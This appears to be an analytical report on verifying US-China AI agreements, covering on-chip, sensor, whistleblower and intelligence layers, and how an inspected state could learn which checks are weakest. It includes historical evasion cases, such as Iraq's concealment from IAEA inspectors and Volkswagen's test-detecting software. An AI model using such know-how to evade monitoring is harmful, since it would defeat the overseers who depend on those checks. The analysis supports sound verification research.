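# What an inspected state knows about the weak points in the verification of an AI agreement

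## Verification layers for AI agreements and the estimates attached to them

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep it. Inspectors have had decades to refine their methods for nuclear weapons and materials, but work on verifying artificial intelligence (AI) agreements has barely begun. States might agree to limit the size of the AI systems anyone trains, or to test powerful systems before release, and each would want evidence that the others comply. Researchers usually propose several kinds of check at once, so that the others still work if one fails.

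Most of these checks would operate in data centres the inspected state runs, on chips it owns, and among people it employs. Technical papers call this state the Prover and the inspector the Verifier. The inspector may be an international body or the other party to the agreement. The inspected state may learn which check is weakest before the inspector does. How much that matters depends on how the checks fit together and how much anyone knows about each one's effectiveness.

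### What an agreement might require

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make one of the stricter proposals: a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and halt dangerous research, while today's applications stay in use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mostly at the research organisation RAND, gives milder examples: regular tests of leading models for security risks, public disclosure of how much computation was used to train them, limits on models built for military purposes, and a duty to share access to a model with other countries.

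These rules differ, but checking them involves much the same task. The inspector has to find out which models, data and code a state ran on its chips, and can then apply the tests the agreement prescribes. Verifying compliance doesn't establish that a rule serves its purpose, since a state could keep to a cap on training and still build something dangerous.

Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale computing, which they define as the use of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. Developers of leading models typically work on at least that scale. Monitoring smaller jobs would mean intruding on ordinary computers, and inspectors who rely on samples and approximate measurements would struggle to tell a small violation from noise.

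### Where diplomacy and research stand

The United States and China, the two states that most proposals concern, have no agreement of this kind, but they began to talk in 2026. Beijing announced talks on AI as a formal outcome of the May summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, while Washington at first issued no parallel statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September the two governments agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*); "superintelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred word for AI in general. Before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed to set up a direct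 channel for reporting serious incidents (Business Standard, 2026, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two presidents should next meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

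US and Chinese researchers have gone further than their governments in working out how the two countries might check AI commitments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, sorts the possible methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based ones. The researchers consider some methods more mature than others, and they expect that a mutually acceptable arrangement will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry.

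### Four claims to check

The scheme that Baker and colleagues propose starts with declarations. Organisations that own or use large clusters of AI chips would report, in confidence, what they own and what they run on it. The inspector would then have four claims to check, which the authors call subgoals:

1. Declared uses are what the state says they are. If it reports that it trained a certain model on certain data, it did so.
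2. Declared uses obey the rules. An honest report can still describe a forbidden activity, for instance a deployment that lacked a required approval, which the state hopes nobody will notice.
3. Known data centres do no large-scale work that the state has left out of its declarations.
4. The state has no hidden data centres, and no large collection of chips scattered over many sites, that it could use for violations.

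If all four claims are true, it follows logically that the state has made no large-scale use of AI chips against the rules. Baker and colleagues adapted a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes, so that this deduction would hold. One gap remains, because a state could do a little undeclared work in its known data centres and a little more in a hidden one, staying under the threshold in each but committing a large violation in total. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, with the threshold for each claim set at, say, half the overall figure.

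Each claim that could be false corresponds to a way of breaking the agreement, called a route. Examples include misreporting a declared training run and building a data centre that no inspector knows about.

### The six layers

Baker and colleagues describe six verification layers. They define a layer as a set of similar methods that includes one method for each of the four claims, so a complete layer could verify compliance without the others.

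The on-chip layer uses security features inside the AI chips. Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, could make each chip keep a signed record of its work, so that a certificate ties a model to the code and data that produced it. These records would help inspectors check declared uses and detect undeclared work in known data centres. One proposal for hidden data centres is tamper-proof chips that refuse to run forbidden work. The on-chip layer gives the most direct view of the computation. Its weakness is that the same chips do the work and report on it, and the inspector may distrust the companies that designed and manufactured them.

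Two verification layers use devices separate from the AI chips. Network taps log a random sample of the data that passes between chips, which an analyst can compare with the work the state declared. Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power draw. The inspector uses the readings to estimate how much computing took place and checks whether the declared jobs account for it, while trusted chips re-run random pieces of those jobs to see whether the results roughly match. Neither device helps with undiscovered data centres, so both layers also need a way to find these, such as tracing chips from the factory to their destruction. Engineers could fit some versions of the devices to existing hardware and design them for security above all. But the devices observe the chips only from outside, which leaves a margin of error in which a modest amount of undeclared work could go undetected.

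The remaining three layers depend on people. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations. In interviews, staff may unintentionally reveal a violation by giving the inspector inconsistent answers. National intelligence services gather their own evidence and may succeed without the inspected state's cooperation. All three methods apply to all four claims and exploit the difficulty of keeping a large group silent. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably omit many others who might notice something, such as the workers who build and maintain data centres. A state could respond by confining the secret to a few people whom it vets and watches, and it may need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

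An earlier survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), instead groups ten methods by whose consent they need. Satellite images, customs data and financial intelligence need little or no consent from the suspected state. Inspections of data centres and chip factories require that state to grant access. Location tracking and automatic reporting by chips require rules that bind hardware manufacturers. The grouping shows that much of the most detailed evidence would reach the inspector only with the inspected state's cooperation.

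### Detection probability and where the figures come from

A detection probability is the chance that the inspector notices a violation of a given kind within a stated time. A method that would almost certainly expose a hidden data centre with a million chips might miss one with five thousand. The probability also depends on the time allowed. If a method has a 10 percent chance of exposing a certain violation in any one month, independently of the other months, it has a 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 percent, chance of exposing it within six months and a 1 − 0.9²⁴, or about 92 percent, chance within two years. If the forbidden training run takes six months, the relevant figure is 47 percent. Wasil and colleagues therefore want warnings to be reliable and to come before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage.

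Nobody knows the true detection probabilities, so an analyst who wants to compare layers has to use per-layer estimates. A per-layer estimate is one layer's detection probability, averaged over whatever the analyst does not know about that layer. Suppose she thinks network taps would catch 90 percent of violations of some kind if their design is sound and 10 percent if it has a serious flaw, and considers the two equally likely. Her estimate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50 percent. This is a reasonable summary of her uncertainty, but on her own assumptions the true probability is either 90 or 10 percent.

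Numerical estimates for the technical layers can come only from judgement, because much of the equipment does not exist yet and no one has tested it against a government determined to defeat it. Baker and colleagues attach no number to any layer in their main text, but they judge that the on-chip and off-chip layers "will likely be circumventable" until research and infrastructure make substantial progress.

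The closest thing to a track record is that of the security features in commercial chips, which is mixed at best. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and for establishing trust in hardware. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules despite its high certification. Hobbyists used to break the secure boot of iPhones routinely, but publicly known methods now work only on phones with software several years out of date. This record would be hard to turn into a detection probability for an AI agreement, because commercial products usually face attackers who do not control the factory. Under an AI agreement, the chip designer, the manufacturer, the data-centre operator and the user might all work together at their government's direction. Many of the computer-security experts whom Baker and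 colleagues interviewed said they do not normally plan for this situation.

The same paper also outlines a plausible answer to every problem it identifies, including a range of ways to get around the layers. The answers come from published work, 18 expert interviews and the research team's own attempts to find weaknesses, and the paper had not gone through formal peer review. It makes a case that good layers are possible, but it gives little guidance on how often a layer built next year would catch a violation.

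The published ratings that come closest to numerical estimates are of feasibility. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates the feasibility of dozens of methods as high, medium or low and estimates how long each would take to develop. A registry of chips and their locations rates high, with an estimated development time of less than a year. Tamper-resistant devices that monitor an AI chip and can disable it rate medium, at two to five years. "Medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably develop the missing technology in a year. All the ratings assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and their ratings preliminary, and they have low confidence in most of the ratings. A high feasibility rating also doesn't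 show that a method would detect violations, because a method that is easy to build can be easy to evade.

Governments have long used the layers that depend on people, which are whistleblowers, interviews and espionage, but Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of all three as unclear. Their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a violation needs, how loyal those accomplices are and how well they lie, and the inspected state has some control over each.

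### Redundant layers and alternative routes

Layers that cover the same route are redundant, meaning that a state taking that route has to get past all of them, so each additional layer helps. If three layers each have a 50 percent chance of catching a misreported training run, and their failures are independent, the state has a 12.5 percent chance (0.5³) of escaping all three, and the inspector has an 87.5 percent chance of catching it.

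This calculation depends mostly on the assumption that the layers are independent. If one hidden flaw determines whether all three layers work or fail, the chance of detection stays at 50 percent. Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", but some of the layers they describe rely on the same components or assumptions. Both off-chip layers would probably need trusted computing clusters to analyse what the devices record, so a flaw in those clusters would weaken both. Chips that refuse forbidden work add only partial redundancy against hidden data centres, because inspectors must first find the chip factories, and perhaps the older clusters, by other means. Some links between layers help the inspector, since a state that wants to defeat the on-chip layer may need engineers to find or design a weakness and technicians to tamper with the hardware, and any of them could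 reveal the scheme.

A state that wants to cheat needs only one route. Suppose that the three layers above cover misreported training runs, while a single layer, also at 50 percent, covers hidden data centres. A fourth layer against misreporting would raise the chance of detecting it to about 94 percent, but the chance of detecting a hidden data centre would stay at 50 percent, so the regime would be hardly stronger than its least-watched route. Baker and colleagues avoid this imbalance on paper by requiring every layer to include a method for each of the four claims. A regime assembled in a hurry from whatever methods worked at the time would probably have gaps.

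Wasil and colleagues compare a combination of methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which the solid parts of one slice cover the holes in another. The comparison works only for methods that cover the same route to a violation, since more monitoring at declared data centres does not make up for gaps in the search for hidden ones. For the same reason, an estimate for a whole layer is of little use unless it is tied to a particular route. The same layer might use power sensors to detect undeclared work in a known data centre and chip tracing to find hidden data centres, and the first may work well while the second works badly. A single figure for the layer would blend the two, but a state planning a violation has to choose a particular route and needs to know only which obstacles it would face there.

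## What the inspected state can learn, and what stays hidden from it

A state considering a violation will rarely know everything about the obstacles on its route. Its knowledge falls into three parts, which are easy to confuse because each could be called "knowing the weak point".

### Three things a state may know

The state may know that a layer has a flaw. Its engineers might discover that a network tap misses some of the traffic it should record, so that the detection probability on one route is 10 percent instead of the 90 percent a sound design would give. The state learns nothing from this about the other layers, and whistleblowers might expose any cheating anyway.

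The state may know which layer has the lowest detection probability on a given route. To work this out, it needs information about every layer, since a layer with a flaw can still be the strongest on that route. The weakest layer may also have no flaw. For example, power sensors that work as designed still have a margin of error, and a state can see that without finding a defect.

The state may also know that the inspectors have not noticed the flaw. Inspectors who have found it can repair the device, add another check, or leave the device as it is and watch more closely. In the last case, a state that relies on the flaw risks being caught.

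The state's risk of being caught depends heavily on whether the inspectors know about the flaw it has found. Suppose a violation that exploits the flaw in the taps carries a 10 percent risk of detection if the inspectors don't know about the flaw, and an 80 percent risk if they do and have secretly added a second check. If *u* is the state's probability that they don't know, its overall risk is 0.1*u* + 0.8(1 − *u*), or 0.8 − 0.7*u*. At *u* = 0.9 the risk is 17 percent, and at *u* = 0.5 it is 45 percent. A state that will accept a risk of at most 25 percent has to be at least 79 percent sure that the inspectors have missed the flaw, even if it is certain that the flaw exists.

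An inspected state's engineers can find a flaw in a device by examining it. Ranking the weak points requires someone who can compare flaws in devices with the loyalty of staff and the reach of foreign spies. To judge whether the inspectors have noticed a flaw, the state has to observe them or guess. An honest state can know as much about the flaws as one that is cheating.

### Running the facility

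The inspected state or companies under its authority run the data centres every day, while inspectors visit or read what their devices have recorded. Baker and colleagues think a host government may reasonably be expected to detect a violation on its territory sooner than an international inspector would. They suggest that inspectors could treat a host's failure to report a violation as a sign that it was involved.

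Daily operation also gives the state data that the inspector lacks. Inspectors would like to use measurements such as power draw to tell whether a group of chips is training a model or doing something else. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult against a determined state, but possible if the inspector gets temporary access to the code, because it would then have measurements correctly labeled with the workload that produced them. The state already has such labels for every job it has run.

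The same imbalance affects compute accounting, in which the inspector compares the work the chips seem to have done with the work the declared jobs needed. The inspector has to assume how efficiently the state's software uses its chips. Baker and colleagues report that training commonly reaches around 50 percent of the theoretical maximum. If the inspector assumes 50 percent and the state's engineers have reached 60, the declared jobs need only five-sixths of the chip time allowed for them. That leaves about 17 percent of the capacity unaccounted for, even if every sensor works perfectly. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector assume a high efficiency instead. This closes the gap but can make an honest state with mediocre engineers appear to be cheating, so they also suggest offering such a state technical help.

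An operator can also rehearse by running a job and reading its own meters to see what the inspector's sensors would record. The rehearsal may not show what the inspector would conclude from that record, because the analysis can take place on chips that the inspector supplies and guards, and the state may see only a pass or a fail. The state learns more if it knows the tests. Disclosing them reassures the state that the inspectors aren't extracting its secrets, but it also makes the tests easier to cheat.

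Visits also reveal information to the inspected state. Host representatives have constantly accompanied nuclear inspectors for decades, and Baker and colleagues suggest handling concerns about AI inspectors in a similar way. Escorts can see which racks the inspectors open and how long they spend on each. If the inspectors respond to an ambiguous reading by asking for clarification or a closer look, the state learns that something has caught their attention.

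### Holding the equipment

Chips and monitoring devices are made in large numbers of identical units. Whoever holds them can take some apart, and any design flaw found in one will be present in the rest. One hardware-security expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken the security guarantees of every hardware security module (a component reserved for security functions) they had obtained.

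The agreement would include an examination of the off-chip devices by the inspected state. A network tap inside a data centre could also be a spying device, and no government would install it on trust. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the inspected state should scan the devices, tear down a random sample of them and oversee their manufacture and assembly. These precautions protect the state's secrets, but they also teach its engineers exactly how the devices work. The inspector knows the agreed design too, so the state would gain an advantage only if it looked harder for flaws and kept what it found to itself.

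The state can study the AI chips more thoroughly than the inspector can, because it may own hundreds of thousands of them and can examine as many as it likes, while the inspector sees samples. A flaw in a chip also lasts longer than one in software. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a report on Chinese vulnerability rules from the Atlantic Council, a think tank, compares software vulnerabilities to raspberries because they "go bad fast", as companies patch their products and the flaws that intelligence services have stored become useless. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so the state might keep much of the benefit of a flaw for years after an inspector discovered it.

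### Designing and making the chips

A state whose own companies design its AI chips knows more from the start. The designer has the full layout, the test results and a list of known defects, and it normally has the authority to approve changes to the chip's built-in software. It also knows the chip's true performance. Baker and colleagues consider the possibility that an untrusted designer would state false specifications, which would make any accounting based on them inaccurate.

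Outsiders often learn little about hardware flaws. Intel said that its own staff found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities it reported discovering in 2024. Nvidia said that it had no bug bounty programme to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Academics told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to attack their products.

Inspectors could respond by demanding the design and checking it against real chips. Laboratories already know how to strip a chip layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope, although modern chips can have up to 100 layers. The comparison would show whether the chip matches the disclosed design, but inspectors would still have to search for flaws in a design that the designer's engineers have worked on for years.

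In an agreement between the United States and China, both countries would have some domestic chips. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have all built or announced versions of confidential computing, a set of features that protects data while a chip processes it. But a government does not automatically know what its companies know, and how much it can learn from them depends partly on the law.

### Laws on vulnerability reports

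China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect on 1 September 2021, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital laws, lists them as still in force. According to Cary and Del Rosso, companies that do business in China must report vulnerabilities in their products, or in products they use, to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. Researchers may not publish a vulnerability before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. In December 2021 the press reported that regulators had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it had not reported a serious flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software.

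The ministry has to pass the reports to the police ministry and to China's national computer emergency centre. Cary and Del Rosso found that the centre's partners with access to the reports include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The Ministry of State Security also runs its own database, to which 151 companies supply at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, at least 141 of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso think it almost certain that the ministry evaluates these for use in attacks. They are more cautious about the effect of the 2021 rules. Microsoft reported that Chinese hacking groups used more previously unknown flaws afterwards and called the rules a likely cause, but it had less than a year of data.

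The duty reaches the equipment that matters for an AI agreement, since *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), part of a report to the US Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes it as covering hardware as well as software. It is less clear what an engineer may then tell a foreign inspector. *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, from the security company Recorded Future, describes a plain ban on disclosure to foreign entities. *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021), a short news summary from Vumetric, mentions an exception for the product's manufacturer, even if it is abroad. On that reading, a Chinese engineer who found a flaw in a monitoring device could warn its foreign manufacturer but not the foreign inspectors who relied on it, unless they were also the manufacturer.

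The United States has no such duty. Cary and Del Rosso point out that its system relies on voluntary reports to the companies concerned, and the Vulnerabilities Equities Process applies only to flaws the government has itself learned of. The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosure the default unless the agencies find "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw, in which case the government can keep it for operations or intelligence. The National Security Agency, which collects signals intelligence, runs the secretariat that oversees the process, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*.

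Neither government wrote these rules for AI verification, but the rules would let either one keep quiet about a flaw in an inspector's device. The Chinese government would probably hear of more flaws, because it collects those that private companies find. The US government would depend more on its own agencies and on what companies choose to share. The US process may also change. *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) argues that a coming wave of vulnerabilities found with AI requires the government to change how it retains flaws for offensive use.

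### Knowing its own staff

The state can estimate better than the inspector how likely someone is to report a violation, since it picks the accomplices itself. If each accomplice independently has the same small chance *r* of telling the inspector during the project, the chance that at least one of *n* accomplices does so is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With 50 accomplices, this is about 39 percent if *r* is 1 percent and about 10 percent if *r* is 0.2 percent. A security service that has investigated all 50 people might be able to tell these two workforces apart, but an outsider hardly could.

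Unlike Baker and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart judge whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, and they point to strong precedent. The disagreement is largely about *n* and *r*, and the inspected state is the party with evidence on both.

Inspectors can partly offset the state's advantage. Baker and colleagues propose that the relevant employees regularly visit a building the inspector controls, with visits of equal length so that nobody stands out. The state would decide whom to send, but the inspector could check the list against publications and social media, test whether each visitor has the knowledge the job requires, and consider whether the number of people is normal for the work.

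The state's own estimate is also less reliable than it looks. People who intend to report a violation have good reason to seem loyal, and officials who vouch for their staff have reasons to be optimistic about them. The state probably knows *n* almost exactly but *r* only roughly.

### The six layers compared

No state has yet operated these layers under an AI agreement, so the comparison below is a judgement about who would hold which information, based on the arrangements Baker and colleagues describe.

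| Layer | What the state can learn | What the inspector can learn | Who is better placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Flaws, by examining as many chips as it likes; the full design if the designer is domestic | The disclosed design, the state of sampled chips, the chips' signed records | The state if its own companies design the chips; otherwise often the designer and its government |
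| Network taps | The agreed design, the behaviour of identical units, all the traffic in the data centre | The same design, a random sample of the traffic, its own methods of analysis | Roughly even on the device; the state on the traffic; the inspector on the analysis |
| Analog sensors | What the sensors record for each real job, and how efficiently its chips work | The readings, the declared jobs, the results of re-running parts of them | The state |
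| Whistleblower programmes | How many people know, how it vetted them, how closely it watches them | Whether anyone has come forward, and with what | The state on the chance of a report; the inspector on whether one has arrived |
| Interviews | Whom it sends, how it prepares them, what they tell it afterwards | The answers, and the inconsistencies between them | The state before the interviews; the inspector after them |
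| National intelligence | Its own secrecy measures, and the foreign sources it has caught | Its own sources, or whatever a friendly government passes on | The inspector's side |

The inspected state has the greatest advantage against analog sensors, because it doesn't need a flaw to exploit, and the least against intelligence gathering. A complete ranking of verification methods would have to include both.

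### Where the state's knowledge stops

Much of the state's advantage disappears if it bought its chips abroad, because the designer knows the layout and the unpublished defects, while the buyer has to work them out from the finished product. If the designer's government is also the inspector, it may know more about the on-chip layer than the inspected state does. An American inspector could ask Nvidia about chips in Chinese data centres, although the voluntary system would not require Nvidia to answer. The buyer still has ways to catch up. Baker and colleagues cite reports that thieves have already taken much of the leading chip designs, and China's reporting duty covers foreign companies that do business there, so a designer might have to report its own product's flaws to the ministry.

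Testing a layer can also expose what the state is doing. Its engineers can examine a spare unit on a workbench with little risk, unless the regime traces chips and inspectors ask where that one went. Trying out a flaw in a monitored data centre is riskier, because seals and cameras may record it and because it takes people who could report it. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would by default know about a change to an existing chip design, and that it would leave a paper trail with several levels of approval. Few people are experts in attacking hardware. One academic estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware-security researchers, with perhaps a handful of very good groups on the offensive side, who all know each other. An inspector could plausibly offer most of the leading ones a chance to report.

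Even a test that draws no reaction is weak evidence that the inspectors cannot detect the violation. Suppose the state thinks it equally likely that the inspectors can or cannot see a small trial violation, and that inspectors who can see it protest half the time and otherwise stay silent to gather more evidence. After a silent trial, the probability that they can see it is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5), or one-third. The state is then 67 percent sure that the inspectors are blind to the method, less than the 79 percent needed by the state in the earlier example. If the inspectors decided afresh each time whether to protest, a second silent trial would raise the figure to 80 percent, but inspectors who could see both trials would have a 75 percent chance of protesting at least once. If they had instead decided to wait for a larger violation, they would probably stay silent both times, and the second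 trial would add little evidence.

Secrecy divides what the state knows among people who may never share it with each other. Intelligence officers may know of a flaw in a chip, data-centre staff know how the sensors behave, and a counterintelligence service knows which engineers seem unreliable. Someone has to combine these facts to rank the layers, and each person who sees all of them is another who could reveal them. The compartments that protect a violation against whistleblowers therefore make it harder to plan well. Ordinary bureaucracy adds to the problem. Cary and Del Rosso found that China's compulsory reporting undercut the government's own voluntary databases. One of these published fewer vulnerabilities after the rules took effect, and in 2022 it stopped publishing flaws in industrial control systems. The Alibaba case suggests that companies don't always tell their government what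 they find, even when the law requires it.

The state also doesn't know which units the inspector will check. Suppose it has tampered with 100 of 10,000 chips, and the inspector opens 100 chips at random and always recognises tampering. The chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is about 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. A state that knew the sampling plan could tamper only with chips outside the sample and reduce that chance to zero. Even perfect knowledge of the chip's design would not tell it which chips to avoid. However, random sampling protects only against changes to particular units. If the flaw is part of the design, every chip has it, and the inspector will find no evidence of tampering in any of them because the state has altered nothing.

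The inspected state knows least about foreign intelligence. It knows of the sources it has caught and can only guess at the rest, so it may be caught even if it has correctly identified the weakest of the other five layers of verification. International inspectors have often depended on such sources, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI regime could publish some of its methods for outsiders to test and keep others secret, so that a state would have to fear checks it has never heard of.

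Finally, a secret flaw may not stay secret. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports research by Google's threat-intelligence group, which counted 5,045 disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. The group warns that public data undercount the ones found by AI. If AI makes flaws easier to find, the inspected state can find more of them, but so can the inspector and others, and each side has less reason to assume that it alone knows about a flaw. These figures mostly cover commercial products that thousands of people examine. A monitoring device used by only a few governments would attract far fewer outside researchers, and a flaw in it might stay hidden for much longer.

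## Cases from past inspections

Governments have hidden forbidden work from inspectors, mostly in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Several of these cases later became public in enough detail to compare what the state knew with what it managed to hide. The states had learned how and when the inspectors worked, what they suspected, or the limits of a technical method. None of the cases involves AI, and the inspectors relied mainly on visits, declarations and intelligence, with few devices of the kind an AI agreement would need.

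### Procedure and timing

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, so it had to declare its nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check it. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year. They knew little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), a chief inspector's account of the searches that followed the Gulf War. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of conversations with IAEA officials published by the US national laboratory PNNL, one participant counts four accessible locations among hundreds of buildings. Another recalls that inspectors came in April and November, and that between visits Iraq could use even the inspected buildings for something else.

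Iraq knew these arrangements because it had agreed to them, and it may also have had help from inside the IAEA. An article published by the Middle East Policy Council reports that an Iraqi physicist, Abdul-Wahid al-Saji, served as an IAEA inspector and that Iraq gradually learned the Agency's procedures. The government put secret research into buildings that inspectors never entered. Officials rehearsed answers for days before each visit and led the inspectors along set paths that kept those buildings out of sight. The details of the visits come from Khidir Hamza, a senior Iraqi physicist who defected. The article needs some caution because it also repeats a claim that Iraq still had three or four hidden bombs in 1998, which searches after the 2003 invasion did not support. But the IAEA accepts the main point. In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004), then head of the Agency's Iraq office, concluded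 that Iraq had carried out most of its clandestine activities in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha and had escaped detection for a decade.

In 1981 a former inspector complained in *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector* that the Agency gave prior notice of its visits to Iraq and had too little authority there, which left many opportunities to divert material. Both sides could therefore see where the inspections were weak. The following year Iraq began exploring the enrichment method that became its main route to a bomb. Only Iraq knew what was in the other buildings, and the inspectors had no right to go and look. Baute explains that governments had not given them this right because those governments were convinced that states which had signed the treaty would keep to it.

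The clearest use of timing came after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. That November, the IAEA inspected Iraq's highly enriched uranium, about 26 kilograms by the Middle East Policy Council's figures, and found it in place. Iraq later admitted that it had planned to take all the uranium after the inspection, enrich part of it further and turn it into metal for a single bomb by April 1991. Inspectors normally came in April and November, so the plan would have fitted almost exactly into the gap before their next visit. It is an inference that Iraqi planners chose the dates for this reason, and a government expecting a war would have wanted its bomb as early as possible anyway.

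The November inspection correctly found that the uranium was there. An inspection of this kind would almost certainly have detected missing uranium, but it could not detect a plan to remove uranium a week later. The probability of detecting a diversion completed within five months was therefore close to zero, however accurate the measurements were, unless something prompted an extra visit.

The war that began in January 1991 stopped the work. At the height of the bombing, Iraqi staff moved the irradiated uranium to pits on farmland, and they readily showed it to the first inspectors, who arrived in May. Iraq gave details of its plan to extract the uranium from the reactor fuel only in 1995, after Hussein Kamel defected. Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had supervised the weapons programmes. Routine inspections had not exposed the secret buildings or the plan.

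Inspected parties outside arms control have also used their knowledge of procedure to deceive inspectors. US regulators test the exhaust of new car models in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. From the 2009 models onwards, Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised signs of the test, such as a steering wheel that did not move, and only then turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software was in about 480,000 cars in the United States and 11 million worldwide.

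In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of a few diesel cars on ordinary roads, for a non-profit group that had expected American diesels to be clean. When regulators asked about the high readings, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars, but they failed again. It admitted the deception in September 2015, when approval of its 2016 models was at stake. The company knew every detail of the official test but could not prepare for one that nobody had announced. The researchers could run their test because anyone can obtain a car and drive it. Outsiders cannot do this with a government's data centre, so a state that had fitted its conduct to the official checks would have less to fear from chance discoveries.

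### What the inspectors suspected

After Iraq's defeat, the United Nations Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear part, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Inspectors could now go anywhere without notice, so Iraq could no longer tell from the rules which buildings were safe. Its intelligence services tried instead to find out where the inspectors meant to go.

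Tucker (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, described these efforts after serving as an UNSCOM inspector. Iraqi agents bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms and offices, tapped their telephones, listened to their radio traffic and placed spies in UNSCOM's Baghdad office. Iraq also insisted on 15 hours' notice before UN helicopters flew to distant sites, so that it could stand down its air defences. Inspectors named only a large block of airspace, but this still gave Iraq a useful warning if it had something to hide there. In August 1995, after defecting, Kamel met UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, in Jordan. By the account Tucker cites, Kamel recognised Ekeus's interpreter as an agent he had planted himself.

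Iraq used what it knew about the inspections to clear some sites before the inspectors arrived. It also tried to work out how much the UN agencies had discovered, and declared little more than that, so that its declarations "came increasingly to resemble Western intelligence assessments", as Tucker put it. The UN was slow to respond, partly because its staff were used to exchanging information openly. Eventually it set up secure rooms, restricted the circulation of reports and stopped telling Iraq everything it knew.

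It is hard to judge how much the spying achieved. The first surprise visits to undeclared sites produced a great deal of evidence, but after 1992 inspectors repeatedly found nothing at places that foreign intelligence services had pointed out. Tucker attributes this partly to Iraqi surveillance, and reports that some sites had been cleaned so thoroughly that the Iraqis seemed to have expected the inspectors. But many suspect sites may have been empty all along. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded in *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) that Iraq's capability in weapons of mass destruction "was essentially destroyed in 1991".

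An inspector at the time could not easily have told these explanations apart. Suppose she thinks a site is as likely to hold banned material as not, and that a surprise visit always finds any material there. If she knows the visit was a surprise, an empty site proves that there was none. If she believes that Iraq learns of 40 percent of visits in time to clear the site, an empty site leaves a probability of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29 percent, that it held material until recently. If she believes that Iraq learns of every visit in time, the probability stays at 50 percent.

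Iraq's advance knowledge of inspections hurt it once it had little left to hide. It wanted the UN to lift economic sanctions, which required inspectors to certify that it had disarmed, and its record of spying and concealment made every empty site weaker evidence that it had. An honest state that learned too much about its inspectors would have the same problem. The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam also had a reason to leave some doubt, because he wanted Iran to believe that Iraq might still have weapons of mass destruction.

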